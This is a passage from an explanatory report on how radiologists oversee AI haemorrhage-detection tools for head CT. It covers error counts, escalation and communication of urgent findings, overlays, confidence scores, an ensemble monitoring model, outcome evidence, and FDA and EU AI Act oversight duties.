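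In the Moscow counts, the tools made 338 errors: 293 false alarms and 45 misses. The radiologists' reports were right on all 338. The tools were correct on the other 3,071 scans, and the reports were wrong on 16 of those, or 0.5 per cent. That share is low partly because most of the correct results were normal scans that the tools had not flagged. The reports contradicted 12 of the 1,056 correct flags, or 1.1 per cent.

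The correction score is based only on the final report, so a radiologist who never opened the AI result can still get credit for correcting it. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that the radiologists noticed every error.

Departments should also count false alarms and misses separately. On 1,000 scans, 100 of which show bleeding, the illustrative tool raises 63 false alarms and misses 10 bleeds. A radiologist who rejected every false alarm but overlooked the same 10 bleeds would still have corrected 86 per cent of the tool's errors.

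Published override rates are a poor benchmark. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, tabulates rates for 11 products, from 13.4 per cent for RapidAI ICH to 22.7 per cent for Zebra Medical's tool. It defines an override only as a case in which radiologists disagreed with the AI's finding, and gives no source for any product's rate in the table. The discussion section cites a study of Caire ICH for the range, but that product is not among the 11. Several products in the table do not appear in the studies included in the meta-analysis. The table also lists RAPID ICH and RapidAI ICH separately, with different rates, although RapidAI sells RAPID ICH.

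The rates are also hard to reconcile with direct counts. The meta-analysis gives a rate of 17.3 per cent for Aidoc's tool, but radiologists disagreed with that tool on only 3.3 per cent of scans in Berlin and, according to figures in Ridley's article, 3.1 per cent in Wisconsin. The tabulated rates might be shares of flags rather than scans. About 19 per cent of the flags in Wisconsin were false, which is close to 17.3 per cent, but the meta-analysis does not state which denominator it used.

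The meaning of an override rate depends on its denominator. Radiologists who rejected 17 per cent of a tool's flags could have been right every time if 19 per cent of those flags were wrong. But if they rejected 17 per cent of all results from a tool that was wrong on 7 per cent of scans, at least 10 of every 17 rejections would have been mistakes.

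## When should the radiologist escalate, and to whom?

A radiologist may need help from different people in one night, depending on the problem. The emergency doctor can treat the patient but can't switch off a faulty tool, and the team that runs the tool can't determine whether a bright spot on the scan is blood.

| What has happened | Whom she contacts | What she needs | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
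| She sees a finding that could change treatment now | The treating doctor, and often the stroke team or the neurosurgeon on call | A treatment decision | Within minutes |
| She can't tell whether a bright spot is blood | A second radiologist, ideally a neuroradiologist | An independent reading | Before the next decision that depends on the answer |
| The tool seems to be malfunctioning | The team that runs it | A repair, a restriction or a shutdown | During the shift, if it could affect other patients |

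### Calling with an urgent finding

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, recommends that radiologists deliver urgent findings in a way that reasonably ensures the treating doctor receives them in time. A phone call or a conversation in person is enough, and an electronic message is acceptable if the system records that someone has acknowledged receiving it. The radiologist should document the date, time and method of the communication and the name of the person she told, preferably in the report or the patient's record.

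The College sets no specific limit in minutes. *Actionable findings and the role of IT support* (2014), from one of its working groups, divides findings into those that need communication and a clinical decision within minutes, hours or days. *Develop a process for communicating results based on criticality*, a page from the American insurer NORCAL Group, puts intracranial haemorrhage in the "minutes" category. The radiologist usually speaks to the doctor directly about findings in that category, according to *Communication of Actionable Information* by Boland, Duszak and Larson.

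Hospitals set their own exact time limits for communicating critical results. UAMS Medical Center's *Communication of Critical Imaging Results Policy* (2023), for example, allows one hour after interpretation for a call about certain abdominal findings. A limit like this starts only when the radiologist reads the scan, so a hospital could meet it even if the scan had waited three hours in the queue.

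In Britain, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Alerts and notification of imaging reports* (2022) lists new cerebral haemorrhage, acute stroke and herniation among the findings that may need a "CRITICAL" alert. The system sends the alert to the referring doctor with the finished report, and someone should also phone if treatment can't wait. A results team can make some of these calls, but its staff only tell the doctor that a report is ready. If the finding is life-threatening, or the team is off duty, the guidance recommends that the radiologist phone the doctor personally. A group led by the Royal College of Radiologists produced the guidance, and the college's *Recommendations on alerts and notification of imaging reports* (2022) gives 2025 as the date for the next review.

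An older British audit shows why an electronic alert alone may be inadequate. Duncan, Dugar and Howlett (2017) found that only 26 of 154 radiology departments had a system that recorded whether doctors had read their reports, and only 11 of those 26 regularly monitored it.

When the radiologist phones about the man who fell, she gives the side and thickness of the bleed, says he is on an anticoagulant, and asks the doctor to repeat the finding back. They also agree which of them will call the neurosurgeon, because otherwise each may leave it to the other. If nobody answers, she tries the senior emergency doctor or the nurse in charge.

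The radiologist makes this call even if the emergency team can already see the AI's flag. The flag doesn't show whether the bleed is new or whether it is pushing the brain aside. It can also lead the emergency doctor to assume that a radiologist has confirmed the bleed, while the radiologist assumes that the doctor has acted on it. Doctors who grow used to alerts may also be reassured when no alert appears. The Academy cites a similar concern from the European Society of Radiology about alerts on ordinary reports.

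The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* advises against communicating AI outputs until a qualified reader has incorporated them into normal reporting.

### When clinicians get the alert first

Some products nevertheless alert clinicians directly. *Revolutionizing Acute Stroke Care* counts 29 stroke triage products that American regulators authorised between 2018 and 2024, of which eight have mobile apps and four send emails. An early alert can bring a team together while the radiologist reads the scan, but a doctor may start treatment based on the alert. In a letter described by the American College of Radiology (2023), Wald and Kunst warn that manufacturers' instructions often do not reach emergency and stroke staff. Some recipients may therefore not realise that the alert is only a prompt to look at the scan.

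*Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a June 2026 review, reports that up to 20 to 30 per cent of notifications from triage systems are false. The share was far higher in the veterans' network. If the tool there had sent its flags straight to the treating doctors, someone would have had to withdraw about ten a day.

Emergency doctors can open the images themselves. In AI-REACT, emergency doctors with the AI's help found about as many critical abnormalities as radiologists did without it, but the AI's marks also led to more false positives. If an emergency doctor agrees with an alert after seeing the marks, that agreement is therefore only limited evidence that the alert is correct.

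After a false bleeding alert, doctors may have reversed an anticoagulant, lowered the patient's blood pressure or arranged a transfer. If they suspected an ischaemic stroke, they may have withheld a clot-dissolving drug that works less well with every minute of delay. A false alert for a blocked artery can lead doctors to call in a treatment team or send the patient to another hospital.

Suppose an AI tool alerts the emergency team to a bleed, but the bright band it marked is only a thickened falx. As soon as the radiologist recognises this, she phones the doctor who received the alert, before finishing her report. She explains that the marked band isn't blood, that she hasn't read the rest of the scan yet, and that the doctor should hold any anticoagulant reversal until she calls back. She then finishes reading the scan, because a bleed elsewhere could still justify reversal.

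On the second call, the radiologist asks what the patient has already received and who else knows about the alert. The emergency doctor is usually best placed to tell the neurosurgeon or the receiving hospital, but the radiologist and emergency doctor should explicitly agree on who will do it. If the patient has already had a reversal drug, the treating doctors have to decide when to restart his blood thinner. The report should mention the false alert and its withdrawal, since a doctor coming on shift may still see the original alert on a phone.

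Under the British guidance, a correction can require an alert even if it makes the finding less serious. The guidance was written for radiologists' reports, but the same reasoning applies to AI alerts. If treatment could start at any moment, the radiologist should withdraw a mistaken AI alert within minutes.

### When she still can't settle the reading

How soon the radiologist needs a second opinion depends on the patient's next treatment. If a dose of anticoagulant is due at eight, an answer at seven may be soon enough. If the patient's doctors are about to give a clot-dissolving drug, the radiologist needs an answer immediately. On a night shift, the second reader may be a neuroradiologist on call, a teleradiology service or a specialist at the regional neurosurgical centre. Running the same software again on the same images is no substitute for a second reader, because it will probably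 repeat any mistake it made the first time.

If no colleague can answer in time, the radiologist phones the treating doctor and explains where the spot is, how likely she thinks a bleed is, and what would settle the question. She can also issue a preliminary report, which the American College of Radiology describes as a way to direct immediate care. If the final reading differs significantly from the preliminary one, the treating doctors need to be told as soon as possible, and the final report should record that someone told them.

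### A flag on a signed report

An AI flag can arrive after the radiologist has signed the report if the tool processes the scan slowly. Some hospitals have also deliberately run the tool after the radiologist's reading, as a second check. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes two studies that used a haemorrhage tool this way.

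In either case the radiologist reopens the scan and examines the marked place on the original slices. If the flag is false, she leaves the report alone and logs her decision. If the flag is right and could change the patient's care, she phones before writing the addendum, because the doctors may be acting on the original report. The British guidance gives the example of a head CT first reported as showing no acute stroke, with an addendum describing early ischaemia. It recommends an "ADDITION" alert for such changes, along with a call if the patient needs immediate treatment. For a trace of old blood that the team already knows about, an addendum is enough.

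If the man who fell was sent home on the basis of the first report, somebody has to reach him before he takes his next tablet. The radiologist would normally ask the referring doctor to contact him, but the American parameter allows for cases where she can't reach the doctor quickly and has to tell the patient herself. Someone also has to be responsible for late flags. If the tool sends them only to the radiologist who signed the report, and her shift has ended, they may go unseen until her next one.

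### Reporting a faulty tool

The radiologist can log a single missing result, but several in a row suggest a larger problem. The veterans' network had an error rate of one scan in 18. If errors were independent, any given three consecutive scans would all fail about once in 6,000 times. Three failures in a row are a good reason to phone the team that runs the tool, especially if all three scans came from the same scanner.

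Repeated false alarms don't always need to be escalated. Most tools occasionally flag a thickened falx, and the radiologist only needs to log it. But if the software marks the same streak in several patients from one scanner, the scanner may be at fault. The radiologist should then also tell the radiographers, because the streak could hide a bleed from her as well as from the software.

It is easy to suspect that an update has changed the tool, but hard to prove it from one night's scans. Over 40 scans in a hospital where 3 per cent show bleeding, the illustrative tool would raise about four flags on average, but by chance alone it would raise eight or more in about one such shift in thirty. A sudden run of a new kind of false alarm is better evidence of a change than a high number of flags. Some faults, such as a result attached to the wrong patient or a negative result on a scan with a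 large, obvious bleed, justify an immediate report after one case.

The American College of Radiology's AI parameter sets no threshold for escalating problems within a single shift, so departments have to choose their own. It recommends a governance group that oversees every tool, and a record of each tool's version and support contacts. It also encourages manufacturers to show whether the software is still processing a scan or has rejected it, and why. A governance group that meets monthly can't handle urgent problems overnight, so the radiologist needs the number of someone on call who can suspend alerts, disconnect one scanner from the tool or shut the tool down.

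A useful report gives that person enough to start work:

> As of 03:20, the last four head CTs from scanner 2, taken between 01:55 and 03:05, have no AI result. The scan numbers are attached. Scanner 1 is working normally. The software was updated yesterday to version 4.2. I have now read all four scans without AI. I found one contusion and phoned the emergency team at 02:50. Please check the transfer from scanner 2 and suspend the tool there if you can't fix it. I have told the other night radiologists.

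If the tool gave a wrong output rather than none, the report should also describe what the tool marked, what the images showed, and whether anyone treated a patient based on the output. Telling the other radiologists keeps them from mistaking missing results for negative ones and lets them prioritize unread scans using the patient information in the requests.

### Whether earlier alerts help patients

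Bark, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System*, looked for a benefit to patients at a Swedish university hospital where Zebra Medical Vision's HealthICH+ marked suspected bleeds in the worklist. They studied 2,306 patients scanned between December 2019 and April 2020. In Weissflog and colleagues' summary of the main result, 17 of 139 patients gained 30 minutes or more from AI detection, and none of the 17 had care escalated or emergency surgery as a result.

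These time gains may overstate the software's effect. Bark and colleagues counted a gain whenever the report on a flagged scan arrived faster than the median for unflagged scans of the same priority. About half the flagged scans would beat that median even if the software had no effect, and 140 of 278 did (139 after excluding one patient whose records were inconclusive). Typical reporting times for flagged and unflagged scans did not differ significantly in any category.

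The hospital already had little delay, because radiologists typically reported acute scans within half an hour and neurosurgeons often looked at them sooner. All 17 patients with the larger time savings had routine scans. Eleven of these scans were follow-ups of known diagnoses or recent surgery, three were false alarms, one showed a new tumour, and two showed small subdural haematomas. Seventeen other patients among the 139 needed a higher level of care, and eight had emergency surgery, but none of them gained as much as half an hour.

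A sample of 17 is too small to rule out an occasional benefit. Even if one in six such patients benefited, a sample that size would include none of them about one time in twenty. For new bleeds, the evidence comes from only two people. The measure of benefit would also miss a patient who was helped by stopping an anticoagulant sooner but had no surgery or move to intensive care. The investigators did not re-examine the scans that the tool had cleared, so they couldn't tell whether patients with missed bleeds had waited longer.

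The software might save more time where scans wait longer. The review of high-volume neuroimaging cites a study in which flags cut the average time to a report for outpatients from 674 to 70 minutes.

A study in Israel had a more favourable result. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* (Kotovich, Twig and colleagues, 2023) compared patients with ICH before and after the introduction of a triage tool. Among the 587 adults studied, mortality from any cause at 30 and 120 days was significantly lower afterwards, according to Healio's *Use of AI software led to improved outcomes* (2023). As in Alabama, however, other changes between the two periods could explain the difference. The tool may also have changed who was diagnosed with a bleed. If 30 of 100 patients with known bleeds die, and the software then adds 20 people with tiny bleeds that radiologists used to miss,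 all of whom survive, mortality falls from 30 to 25 per cent even though the number of deaths is the same.

Weissflog and colleagues also cite work by Petry's team in which the average hospital stay fell from 10.92 to 9.62 days after an AI tool was introduced. A shorter stay is welcome, but it is weak evidence of better survival or less disability.

Newer outcome studies mostly concern blocked arteries, and their evidence is clearer for faster treatment than for better recovery. In *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, published in August 2026, the time from CT to the start of the procedure fell from 120 to 99 minutes for patients from primary stroke centres. Neither early improvement nor later function differed significantly across the whole group. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software*, a 2025 meta-analysis,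 found a 28 per cent lower risk of death with the software's alerts, but the confidence interval runs from a 63 per cent reduction to a 41 per cent increase.

Bark and colleagues recommend randomising scans within each priority category. If faster reading lowered deaths among patients with haemorrhage from 30 to 28 per cent, such a trial would need about 8,000 of these patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

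## What can help a radiologist notice an AI error during the read?

A flag alone shows the radiologist that the software suspects a bleed, but not where the bleed is or how strong the evidence is. Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may require explaining an AI system's output and showing its uncertainty. A hospital can display an overlay or a confidence score, hold back the AI result until the radiologist has read the scan, or run other models to check the tool's answer. There is little evidence that any of these measures helps radiologists catch more AI errors on head CT.

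### Overlays

The three common overlays come from different calculations. A segmentation model classifies each tiny block of the scan as blood or not blood, and the viewing software colours the blocks classified as blood. A box-drawing model is trained on scans where people have drawn boxes around bleeds, and it predicts the corners of each new box. A heat map usually comes from a model that only labels the whole scan as positive or negative. Software works back from that label to estimate how much each region contributed to it. The estimate is often coarse, so the brightest part of a heat map may lie beside the finding.

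*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes a Siemens Healthineers prototype that outlines suspected bleeds in stages. The software finds five landmarks on the head, corrects for tilt and removes the skull from the image. One set of networks then classifies the scan as containing a bleed or not. If they detect one, another network outlines the bright areas and labels them by location. Because a different network draws the outline, it doesn't fully explain why the scan was flagged. The related commercial product returns only one image with the message "suspected bleeding" or "processing completed", which gives the radiologist no location to check.

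An overlay helps most when it marks a familiar mimic. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, 85 of one product's 110 false marks lay on the falx or a venous sinus. A radiologist who knows this pattern can go straight to the coronal images and reject most such marks in seconds. But the reviewers found no structure, calcification or artefact that could explain 17 of another product's 98 false marks. A radiologist has to search normal-looking brain before dismissing a mark like that.

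By the same study's calculation, one radiologist using the best of the three tools would have a sensitivity of 96.0 per cent, up from 86.4 per cent, with no loss of specificity. This is the most that overlays could achieve, because the calculation assumes that the radiologist accepts every correct mark and rejects every false one.

Reader studies have found different effects of AI marks on reading time. The radiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment were faster with AI marks, perhaps partly because they had to look at the marks first. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), the junior reader's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds with the AI, and the senior reader's rose from 89 to 103. In the 2023 head CT experiment, annotations did not save time.

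Eye tracking shows in more detail how a box changes a radiologist's search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes and, at least two weeks later, without them. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the readers' eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it longer. The readers also covered more of the lungs and spent 4.9 seconds more on the image, so on average the boxes did not narrow their search. In an earlier mammography experiment by Gommers and colleagues, which the paper discusses, readers with AI support looked longer at the lesions and at less of the rest of the breast, although their accuracy improved.

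Averages can also hide a drop in one reader's accuracy. Twelve of the X-rays contained a nodule but no box. One of Matsumoto's radiologists got 2 of these right in the session with boxes and 8 in the session without them, while the other two did slightly better with boxes. The first radiologist was also by far the fastest, with a median of about 5 seconds per image, and seems to have taken the absence of a box to mean that the image was normal. This result is only a warning, because it comes from three readers and 12 images, and the investigators placed the boxes themselves. On a head CT, a radiologist can guard against the same mistake by switching the overlay off after judging the mark and then searching the rest of the scan on the original slices.

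### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a number attached to the tool's answer, and it is calibrated if it matches how often such answers are right. Among 100 flags scored at 80 per cent, about 80 should be on scans that contain a bleed. If only 55 are, the tool is overconfident. Its scores may still help rank flags, since those scored at 90 per cent may be right more often than those scored at 80, but the radiologist can't treat a score of 80 per cent as an 80 per cent chance of a bleed.

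A score calibrated at one hospital can be badly wrong at another where bleeding is less common, even if the software and image quality are identical. Suppose a developer calibrates a tool at a hospital where 30 per cent of scans contain bleeding. The starting odds of a bleed are 30 to 70, and a score of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, so the evidence in the image has multiplied the odds by about 9.3. At a hospital where 3 per cent of scans contain bleeding, the starting odds are 3 to 97. Multiplying them by 9.3 gives odds of about 0.29, which is a probability of 22 per cent, so only about 22 of every 100 scans that the tool scores at 80 per cent would contain a bleed.

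If the developer calibrates a tool at the quieter hospital, clear results will look too safe at the busier one. A scan there with a displayed bleeding risk of 2 per cent would have a true risk of about 22 per cent. Differences in scanners and image reconstruction can distort the score further. A hospital should therefore compare the scores with its own confirmed results before it lets radiologists rely on them.

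According to *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, the Siemens prototype's score combines how close the model's answer lies to the cut-off between a flag and a clear result with an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The score runs from 50 per cent, which is no better than chance, to 100 per cent. The paper cites 2022 work by Gibson and colleagues in which high scores were associated with accurate answers.

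The investigators tested the effect of having the tool treat every answer with a score below 60 per cent as suspicious, using 2,960 head CTs from Würzburg, Germany. The tool would have missed 3 fewer bleeds, and radiologists would have had 73 more scans to review, or about 24 for each extra bleed found. That is a reasonable amount of extra work, since a second look is short. But the investigators picked this cut-off as the best of ten they tried on the same scans, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Every scan also came from one model of scanner with one protocol, and the investigators recommend re-evaluating the cut-off at any other site.

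With the new cut-off, the tool would still have missed 16 bleeds. It had cleared those scans with a score of at least 60 per cent, so a low-confidence warning would not have flagged most of its misses.

There is less evidence on what readers do with a score once they see it. In a pathology experiment, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), AI assistance increased agreement among readers when the model was confident. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, rose from 0.73 to 0.81. When the model's confidence was low, kappa hardly changed (0.52 without assistance and 0.53 with it). This is encouraging because it suggests that the pathologists relied on the model mainly when it was confident. However, readers can agree on a wrong answer, so a confident error by the model could increase agreement just as easily.

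In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed AI outlines on spinal MRI. Showing them the software's uncertainty raised their average trust in the outlines from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Residents' trust rose most clearly, from 2.8 to 3.7. Physicians who trust the software more and spend less time looking may also catch fewer of its mistakes, even though a developer could present both results as a success.

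### Reading the scan before seeing the AI result

In second-reader mode, a radiologist finishes her own search before she opens the AI result, so the result can't make that search less careful. In concurrent mode, she can see the result from the start. Second-reader mode mainly protects her from being misled when the AI wrongly reports a scan as clear. Experiments on automation bias suggest that such reports are hard to resist.

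A second look with AI may reassure readers more than it changes their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with an AI result. They changed the category of suspicion in 9.7 per cent of readings, while their confidence changed in 19.2 per cent, mostly upwards. No group reread the mammograms without AI, so some of the extra confidence may have come from reading the image twice.

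Readers who commit to an answer first can still abandon it. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, some residents made a correct diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer, then gave it up. Even so, the second look reduced the number of fractures that the residents missed from 129 to 100. Readers may also hold on to a wrong first answer, as some did in the *Calibrating Reliance* experiment.

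The clearest drawback is extra reading time. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules on CT, estimates that second-reader mode added an average of 77.5 seconds per scan, while concurrent mode saved 11.4 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the true effects on reading time are uncertain. A chest CT may also show several marked nodules, each of which takes time to check.

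Second-reader mode should add less time on head CT if the radiologist repeats only part of the search. At a hospital where 10 per cent of scans contain bleeding, the illustrative tool flags about 15 scans in 100. If she spends a minute re-examining the marked place on each of those, this adds an average of about 9 seconds per scan, plus the time to open the results.

Triage makes a fully independent first read difficult. If the software has moved a scan to the top of the worklist, the radiologist knows it is flagged before she opens it. A department can hide the overlay and the score until she has noted her own findings. Urgent scans are then still read sooner, and the overlay doesn't influence where she looks, but she will already suspect an abnormality when she starts.

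These studies cover different scans, readers and tasks, and none compares the two orders on head CT. The case for reading the scan before seeing the AI output therefore rests mostly on how a clear result or an overlay affects the radiologist's search. That argument is strong for a thin subdural bleed that the tool has missed, but weaker for a large clot, which the radiologist would see in either order.

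### Five models that check the commercial tool

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), a Stanford system meant to warn radiologists about doubtful results by comparing a commercial tool with other models. Measuring uncertainty by how much a group of models disagree is an older idea, with a well-known version from 2017. Many earlier methods needed access to the original model or its training data, which companies rarely give to hospitals. EMM needs only the scan and the commercial tool's answer.

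It works in four steps:

1. The same head CT goes to the commercial tool and to five other models. The Stanford team trained these models separately, with different designs, on up to 18,370 scans from a public dataset.
2. Each of the five models decides whether the scan contains a bleed.
3. Software counts how many of the five agree with the commercial tool, which gives a figure of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent.
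4. That percentage places the tool's answer in one of three confidence groups, which the radiologist sees as green, yellow or red, according to Carey, in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*.

The cut-offs depend on what the commercial tool found.

| Confidence in the tool's answer | Agreement if the tool flagged the scan | Agreement if the tool cleared it |
|---|---|---|
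| Increased (green) | 100% | 100% |
| Similar (yellow) | 60 or 80% | 20 to 80% |
| Decreased (red) | 0 to 40% | 0% |

When the tool reports no bleed, the result turns red only if all five models find one. If the tool clears the scan of the 76-year-old who fell, but four of the five models detect the thin rim of blood, agreement with the tool's result is 20 per cent. The radiologist then sees yellow, the signal for ordinary confidence. The team set this strict cut-off because a looser one produced more needless reviews and a smaller gain in accuracy.

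Fang and colleagues tested the system on 2,919 old scans from Stanford, of which 1,315 contained a bleed.

| | Commercial tool right | Commercial tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 (51%) | 138 (5%) |
| At least one disagreed | 848 (29%) | 454 (16%) |

The tool was wrong on 35 per cent of the scans where at least one model disagreed with it, compared with 9 per cent of those where all five agreed. Agreement was highest for large bleeds and bleeding in several places, and mimics such as calcification lowered it.

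The 138 errors with full agreement are the most worrying result. By the paper's counts, 117 were missed bleeds and 21 were false flags. On the 117 scans with missed bleeds, the radiologist would have seen a green signal beside a result that wrongly cleared the scan. Most of the 138 errors involved very subtle bleeds or close mimics, which are also hard for people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

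The commercial tool was unusually weak on these scans. It found only 783 of the 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of about 60 per cent, with a specificity of 96 per cent. A better tool would leave the monitor fewer errors to catch. The team reports similar results for a second, open-source detector with higher sensitivity.

### Gains and needless warnings

Fang and colleagues estimated the benefit by resampling the scans to simulate hospitals with different prevalences. They assumed that radiologists would review every red result and correct any that were wrong. A needless warning is a red signal on a correct result.

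| Prevalence of bleeding | Flags: relative gain in accuracy | Flags: needless warnings | Clear results: relative gain in accuracy | Clear results: needless warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The gain for flags is largest where bleeding is rare, because false flags are most common there. At a prevalence of 5 per cent, only about 46 per cent of this tool's flags would be right, and a relative gain of 38 per cent would raise that to about 63 per cent. Clear results at the same prevalence are already right about 98 per cent of the time, so correcting every miss could improve that figure by only about 2 per cent. Fang and colleagues therefore conclude that warnings on clear results are worthwhile only at a prevalence of 30 per cent.

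That conclusion seems too pessimistic. It compares a relative gain among clear results with a rate of needless warnings that appears to be a share of all scans, and it gives a missed bleed no more weight than an unnecessary look. At a prevalence of 5 per cent, the published percentages give about 4 missed bleeds and 14 needless warnings per 1,000 scans, so about one red signal in five on a clear result would reveal a bleed that the tool had missed. In Moscow, only one disputed flag in 25 was right, but checking each was still worth a minute. However, a radiologist who reads the whole scan would find many of the four bleeds without any warning, so the benefit would be smaller than these figures suggest.

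It is also unclear which row describes an emergency department. The paper's results section links a prevalence of 30 per cent to emergency scans, 15 per cent to inpatient scans and 5 per cent to outpatient scans. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* also describes the benefit for clear results as typical of emergency departments. But the methods section gives measured prevalences of 6.5 per cent for emergency scans, 9.1 per cent for outpatient scans and 34.8 per cent for inpatient scans. If those are right, Stanford's emergency department belongs near the bottom row, where the team found no net benefit from warnings on clear results.

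### What the test leaves open

The five models may not be fully independent of the commercial tool. They were all trained on the same public dataset, and Fang and colleagues do not know whether the tool's developer used it too. If so, the models and the tool could make the same mistakes. The dataset also had a bleeding prevalence of 41 per cent. At a prevalence of 5 per cent, the large models did worse with all the training data than with a quarter of it, possibly because they had adapted too closely to the higher prevalence.

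A peer-reviewed version appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on 16 October 2025. In a May 2026 policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues add that performance differed by patients' gender, age and race. They also point out that failures can come from flawed input data and poor images as well as from uncertainty. A hospital adapting the system to another finding needs labelled scans to train the new models.

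The brief describes no live trial. The published gains come from assuming that radiologists correct every error they review. The test did not measure how radiologists read with the coloured signals in front of them, so it can't show whether a red signal would help them find more of the tool's errors, or whether a green one would make them search less carefully for a subtle bleed.

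## What do regulators, professional bodies and juries expect of the radiologist?

Regulators allow many of the haemorrhage tools sold in the United States only to bring a scan to a clinician's attention sooner. They still expect the radiologist to read every scan as she would without the tool.

### What a triage tool may do in the United States

The FDA created the category "radiological computer aided triage and notification software" in February 2018 and later codified it as section 892.2080 of its device rules (FDA, 2020). Such software analyses images and notifies designated clinicians when a time-sensitive scan is ready for review. According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, the software does not mark the original image or remove scans from the reading queue, and the standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". The FDA's *Product Classification* adds that the software provides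 nothing from its image analysis beyond triage and notification. CuraRad-ICH, a head CT bleed detector cleared in April 2020, belongs to this category (FDA, 2020).

Software that helps to find or characterise an abnormality falls under other sections, which CustomsMobile lists as 892.2070 (image analysers) and 892.2090 (detection and diagnosis software). An image analyser directs the radiologist to places that may be abnormal. Detection and diagnosis software also describes what it finds there, to inform her diagnosis. Neither replaces her own review of the scan.

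The FDA also asks for different evidence in each category. The maker of a triage tool has to report the algorithm's accuracy and show effective triage, for example that clinicians open positive scans sooner. It doesn't have to show that radiologists find more bleeds with the tool. For detection software, the FDA asks for evidence that readers perform better with it. The heat maps in the Geneva study would not fit the triage category, so a similar product may show American radiologists less.

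If a triage tool does not flag the scan of the 76-year-old who fell, this means only that the software has not marked his scan for early reading. A radiologist who takes it as "no haemorrhage" is using the tool for diagnosis, which it was not cleared to do. American doctors may generally use a device outside its cleared purpose, so this isn't an offence in itself. But if the man turned out to have a thin subdural bleed, she would have to explain why she had used the result in a way that the tool's intended use excludes. Her position would be even harder to defend because the labelling must also describe situations in which the tool may fail.

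The rule gives less protection against delay, because it lets the software reorder the queue as long as every scan stays in it.

### What Article 14 asks for on a single scan

The European Union's AI Act addresses oversight more directly in Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems. Most AI tools for head CT will count as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI medical device is high-risk if the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it before sale, as they do for most diagnostic software.

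Article 14 places its duties mainly on the company that makes the tool. The company must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the level of risk, the tool's autonomy and the setting. The company may build them into the software or specify them for the hospital to put in place. Paragraph 4 of the article lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

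The first is to understand what the tool can and can't do, and to monitor it for malfunctions. For the man who fell, the radiologist needs to know that the tool often misses thin subdural bleeds, and to be able to tell whether it found no bleed or returned no result. Telling these apart would have been difficult at Esbjerg, where the display returned images only when the software suspected a bleed.

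The radiologist must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the AI system informs a human decision. A warning in the training material might help a company comply, but it would not show that she searches the falx as carefully after a negative result as she would without the AI.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly with the tools available. For a confidence score, that includes knowing whether the score is calibrated for her hospital's patients.

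The fourth clause lets her decide not to use the tool in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. If she sees a bright rim on a scan that the tool marked as negative, she can still report a bleed. A system that made her enter a long justification before signing would technically leave her this power but discourage her from using it.

The fifth clause covers intervening in the system's operation or safely halting it with a stop button or something similar. At night, the radiologist may have to rely on the person on call for the tool to do this, because a button on her screen might only hide the alerts from her.

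Article 26 adds that the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Under the Act, therefore, having the software installed on her workstation isn't enough to make a radiologist an effective overseer.

### When these duties will apply

The high-risk duties for AI in medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them by a year.

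Many head CT tools may remain outside the high-risk rules even after that date. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Cooley, another law firm, notes that this exemption applies by type and model. A hospital could therefore install a new copy of an old product in 2029 without the oversight features that Article 14 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but whether a public hospital counts as a public authority may depend on national law.

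The content of the duties may also change. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 can be limited. The Commission could therefore limit the company's design duty under Article 14. It could not use this power to limit the hospital's duty to appoint competent overseers, which falls under Article 26.

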